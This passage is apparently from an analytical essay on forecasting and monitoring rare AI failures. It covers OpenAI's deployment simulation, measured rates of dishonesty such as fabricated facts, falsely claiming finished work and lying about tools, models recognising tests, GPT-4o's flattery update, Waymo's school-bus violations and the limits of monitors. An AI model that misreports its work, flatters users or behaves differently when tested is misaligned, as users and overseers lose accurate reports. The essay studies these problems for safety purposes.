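Wu and Hilton suggest a partial solution, choosing a test distribution so broad that it gives some probability to any input the model might meet. If no input is more than k times as likely in real use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most k times the estimated rate. Even with k at a million, an estimated rate of one in a billion would guarantee a rate of at most 0.1% in use. They hope this could expose a model that behaves well only when it can tell it is in training. But someone would have to specify such a distribution,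 and the available methods would have to work on long replies from large models as well as on individual word fragments from tiny ones.

Jones and colleagues recommend building tests from past use or a small trial release, and replaying real conversations serves the same purpose. They also propose updating the forecasts during deployment, which would let developers respond to new kinds of prompts, but only after users had started sending them.

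## What deployed systems show and what monitoring catches

A company whose chatbot is already in wide use can replay real conversations with a new model before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method, *deployment simulation*, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
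2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have a language model grade each reply for known kinds of violation. The share of replies with a violation is the forecast of its prevalence.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

The new model therefore encounters states from real use at roughly their natural frequency, which staged tests and red teaming can't achieve. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

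### Which violations are common

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for nine of the 20 categories. The forecasts come from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4.

| Violation | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
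| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

A fabricated fact is a statement the model presented as true although its private reasoning indicated otherwise, so honest mistakes don't count. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something.

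The four most common violations are all forms of dishonesty, and together they make up about 72% of what the graders flagged for GPT-5.4. Honesty applies in nearly every conversation, so these figures are evidence against the simplest version of the claim about rare states, which is that they account for most violations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Williams and colleagues don't break the rates down by situation, and some of the dishonesty may cluster in unusual conversations. The researchers note, for example, that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

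The table also can't show how often a model breaks a norm when the norm applies. A rate over all replies is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{prevalence} = \text{share of replies where the norm applies} \times \text{violation rate there}$$

If GPT-5.4 states facts in half of its replies, it fabricates one in about 0.6% of those replies. If self-harm comes up in one reply out of 1,000, a prevalence of 3.7 per 100,000 means that the model gives unsafe help in 3.7% of the replies where it comes up. If self-harm comes up in one out of 10,000, the figure is 37%. The rarest violation in the table could therefore have the highest rate in the situations where it can occur.

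Finding out would require counting the replies about self-harm in the same traffic. A published figure for how many users mention suicide in a week can't replace that count, because one user may send many messages and the study left out much of ChatGPT's traffic. Severity matters too. Fabricated facts were 87 times as common as unsafe help with self-harm, so the two would do equal total harm if one unsafe reply about self-harm were 87 times as bad as one fabricated fact.

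### How well the forecasts did

Developers most need to know which violations will become more common with a new model. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model. Violation rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the existing test predicted seven (54%).

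Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the difficult extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the score would be nine out of ten, against seven for the difficult prompts. The extremism rates are also unreliable, since the GPT-5.2 figure is based on about two cases.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was that calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 21 times as high.

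To trace such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, but the rates often differed, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. The team suspects the mismatch arose because it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. Differences between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

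A simpler forecast is that every rate will stay the same as with the previous model. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than this (p = 0.66). It came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. For example, it correctly predicted a large rise in lying about tools, but it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release.

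Violation rates can also change while the model stays the same. In a typical category, they varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next, so a developer who sees a violation become more common can't assume the new model caused it. Updates to the model's background instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could delete files or leak data during the test. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses instead, using about 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside OpenAI. They then gave a model acting as judge pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to identify the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated record in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing,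 when the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

### What a replay can't reach

A replay can find only failures that occur in the conversations it includes. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it recommends red teaming and targeted tests for rarer failures. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Neither oversampling nor a tail forecast would reveal a failure that depends on a new tool or some other state missing from the old conversations.

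The search in step 3 can find new kinds of violation only if they are even more common. It would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared. For GPT-5.4, it found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. Assuming that the search would detect any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, the researchers could rule out new types more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. Extremism and unsafe help with self-harm are only slightly more common than that, so the search might barely have caught them if nobody had known to look for them.

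Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Their forecasts of violation rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for violations involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it lacks the states where those violations now happen.

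### Models that can tell a test from real use

Deployment simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Such recognition left the results of OpenAI's training against covert actions in doubt. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for any thoughts about how others would oversee or grade it.

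| | Real use | Deployment simulation | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation labelled a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The separate copy also identified ordinary tests of coding and mathematics almost every time, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It misclassified some real conversations as tests, mostly when users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

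These results make it unlikely that the model distorts the replay's forecasts much by recognizing that it is being tested. They don't help with rare states, because a developer who wants to test how the model handles an emergency that no user has described still has to invent one, and the model may notice that it is invented.

### A chatbot update that users liked

Some violations become common because people reward them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and small user trials. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test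 specifically for flattery before release.

The case shows that norm violations can occur even when feedback is plentiful. OpenAI had many ratings of the conversations people actually had, but those ratings partly measured how pleasant a reply was. Simulated users had already produced a similar result by rewarding a chatbot therapist for bad advice.

We can't tell from a single case how much each cause contributed. OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought they might have combined to cause the flattery. Replaying old conversations with the update might have exposed the flattery, but only if someone was looking for it. The 20 categories in the later study don't include flattery itself, although one covers replies that reinforce a user's delusions.

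### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's self-driving cars provide a case much closer to the hospital robot's. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. Starting in September 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on before the signals ended.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' behavior. This software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

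The cars therefore broke one norm by following another that should usually take priority. Both norms were already in the system, and a waiting car had often recognised the bus correctly. The conflict appeared after a change to a different part of the software. More examples of cars stopping for school buses might not have revealed the conflict unless they showed what happened during the wait.

The repairs took longer than Waymo expected:

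- **September and October 2025.** Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.
- **November.** Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that staying stopped took priority over clearing the way. The company believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).
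- **December.** Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 cars. The Austin school district lent the company seven buses of different makes and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. A district official told School Transportation News, in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, that two or three more violations followed.
- **January 2026.** One car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating.
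- **November 2026.** NHTSA began to examine whether the repair was adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The finding that most of the counted incidents came after the fix doesn't prove that the update failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period since is much longer. The January case also had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had repaired. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

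The four-hour session shows how hard it is to stage a rare state well. The Independent quotes Waymo describing the session as a collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". A car can learn to recognise signals from parked buses, but they don't reproduce a street where other drivers are ignoring the bus. In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo refused the district's earlier, more cautious proposal to keep the cars off the road during school travel times until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

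### What the school bus cases can prove

These cases show that a carefully tested system can repeatedly break a clear norm in an uncommon state, and the recall report gives an unusually good account of one cause. The cars' failure rate is still unknown because it depends on how many stopped buses they met. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin district reported 19 violations by late 2025, about 1.5 a week. The failure rate would be 1.9% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses in that time, and 0.19% if they had met 10,000.

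The cases also can't show whether the cars were worse than human drivers. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing school buses since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That is far more than the 19 Waymo incidents, but human drivers also met far more buses. A fair comparison would need the number of encounters for both.

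Waymo told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. This can be true even if the cars handle school buses badly, because encounters with stopped buses are a tiny part of the driving the figure covers. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were travelling about two million miles a week. Based on this mileage and its discussions with the company, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before the one that prompted its investigation.

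### Why most alerts about rare violations are false

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first school bus case, but few violations are so easy to recognise. Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies and one in 100,000 breaks a particular norm. A monitor detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. It catches 90 of the 100 violations but also flags about 10,000 harmless replies, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

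If p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The next table applies the same invented monitor to three of GPT-5.4's measured rates and to the example.

| Violation | Per 100,000 replies | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322 | 28,980 | 9,968 | 74% |
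| Sexual content | 110 | 9,900 | 9,989 | 50% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 333 | 10,000 | 3% |
| Example | 1 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, but its alerts become less useful as the violation gets rarer. At one minute per alert, a person would need more than four working weeks to review the 10,090 alerts in the example. Rare violations are therefore harder both to cover in training and to correct after release.

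A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 81 of the 90 real alerts and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. A reviewer then has 91 alerts to read, of which 89% are real, but the two checks together miss 19 of the original 100 violations, compared with 10 for the first check alone.

Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless reply that the first check flagged than to flag any other harmless reply. Real checks are seldom independent. Harmless replies that trigger one monitor usually contain something suspicious, such as a murder in a crime novel or a nurse's question about overdoses, and this may trigger another monitor too. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alerts, 2,000 would remain alongside the 81 real ones, and only 4% of the alerts would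 be real.

Two language models from the same company may also share training data and ideas about what counts as a violation. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, then repeated this with an older OpenAI model. The two rankings differed on only five of 105 pairs of models. Both judges might have been right, but the researchers warn that an OpenAI judge could favour OpenAI's models, and a second OpenAI judge would not correct that.

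School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing vehicles, which gave the district evidence independent of Waymo's software. The district could therefore detect a violation even when the software had misread the scene. By contrast, the remote worker in the January case turned a correct decision to wait into a violation. A human check adds safety only if the person can answer the system's question more reliably than the system can.

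The reported rates also limit how often OpenAI's graders can raise false alarms. If the extremism grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies, it would report at least 100 cases per 100,000, whatever the model did. It reported 4.6 per 100,000, so its false alarm rate can't be much higher than that. But even three false alarms per 100,000 replies would account for most of the reported cases. The study's very low rates are therefore less certain than its high ones, although OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports.

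### Finding unknown failures from users' reactions

A monitor that checks for a fixed list of violations can't detect one that isn't on the list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that starts with the user's mood instead. Language models at OpenAI search past conversations for signs that it got worse, check whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and group the problems they find into themes.

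Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour. Filtering for these conversations would help only modestly. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a certain violation, the rate among the filtered conversations might be one in 50,000, and the judges would still have to recognise it.

A user's reaction can contain information that was missing when the model replied. In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, but the request could have meant either certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, lost all the data and complained. A grader who saw only the code might have accepted it.

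More capable judges were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and they estimated severity more accurately. Sheahan tested them on a collection in which problems were more common than in real use, so a larger share of their alerts would be false there.

The approach works poorly when a violation pleases the user or harms someone else. Many people enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, for example. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges noticed it only because they mistook the distress described in the message for the user's own.

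OpenAI's system uses users' mood to choose which conversations to inspect but doesn't train models to improve that mood, which is an important difference from the GPT-4o update. If a user gets angry because ChatGPT refused a dangerous request, a judge can look at the conversation and decide that the refusal was right. A reward based directly on the user's rating would teach the model to comply.

### From a failure in use to a new query

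Sheahan proposes using these discoveries to find gaps in the Model Spec and to direct safety research. They could also supply preference data. A developer could remove identifying details from the spreadsheet conversation, have the model write a reply that asks which data to delete, and show people both replies. Each such comparison pairs a violation with a compliant reply, which random comparisons from a well-behaved model seldom do. In the monitoring example, the two independent checks left 81 real violations, more than the 44 comparisons about emergencies that the hospital robot's makers needed.

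As in red teaming, the new queries need harmless counterparts, such as a request from a user who clearly wants entire rows deleted. OpenAI already tracks needless requests for confirmation as one of 20 kinds of model misbehaviour, and GPT-5.4 made them in 17.6 of every 100,000 replies.

Privacy limits which failures can become queries. The deployment simulation study used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products. People may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive subjects, so the missing conversations could differ from the rest in the rare states where violations concentrate. A developer can replace a private conversation with an invented one on the same theme, but the replacement may lose the detail that caused the failure.

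Delay is a more serious limit for high-stakes states, because someone has to experience the failure before it can become a query. Eight weeks passed between Waymo's first known school bus violation and the end of its update, although the company owned every car and could change the software remotely. If the hospital robot blocked an emergency team, its makers would hear about it quickly, but they might wait a long time for enough cases to train on, and each case would involve a real patient.
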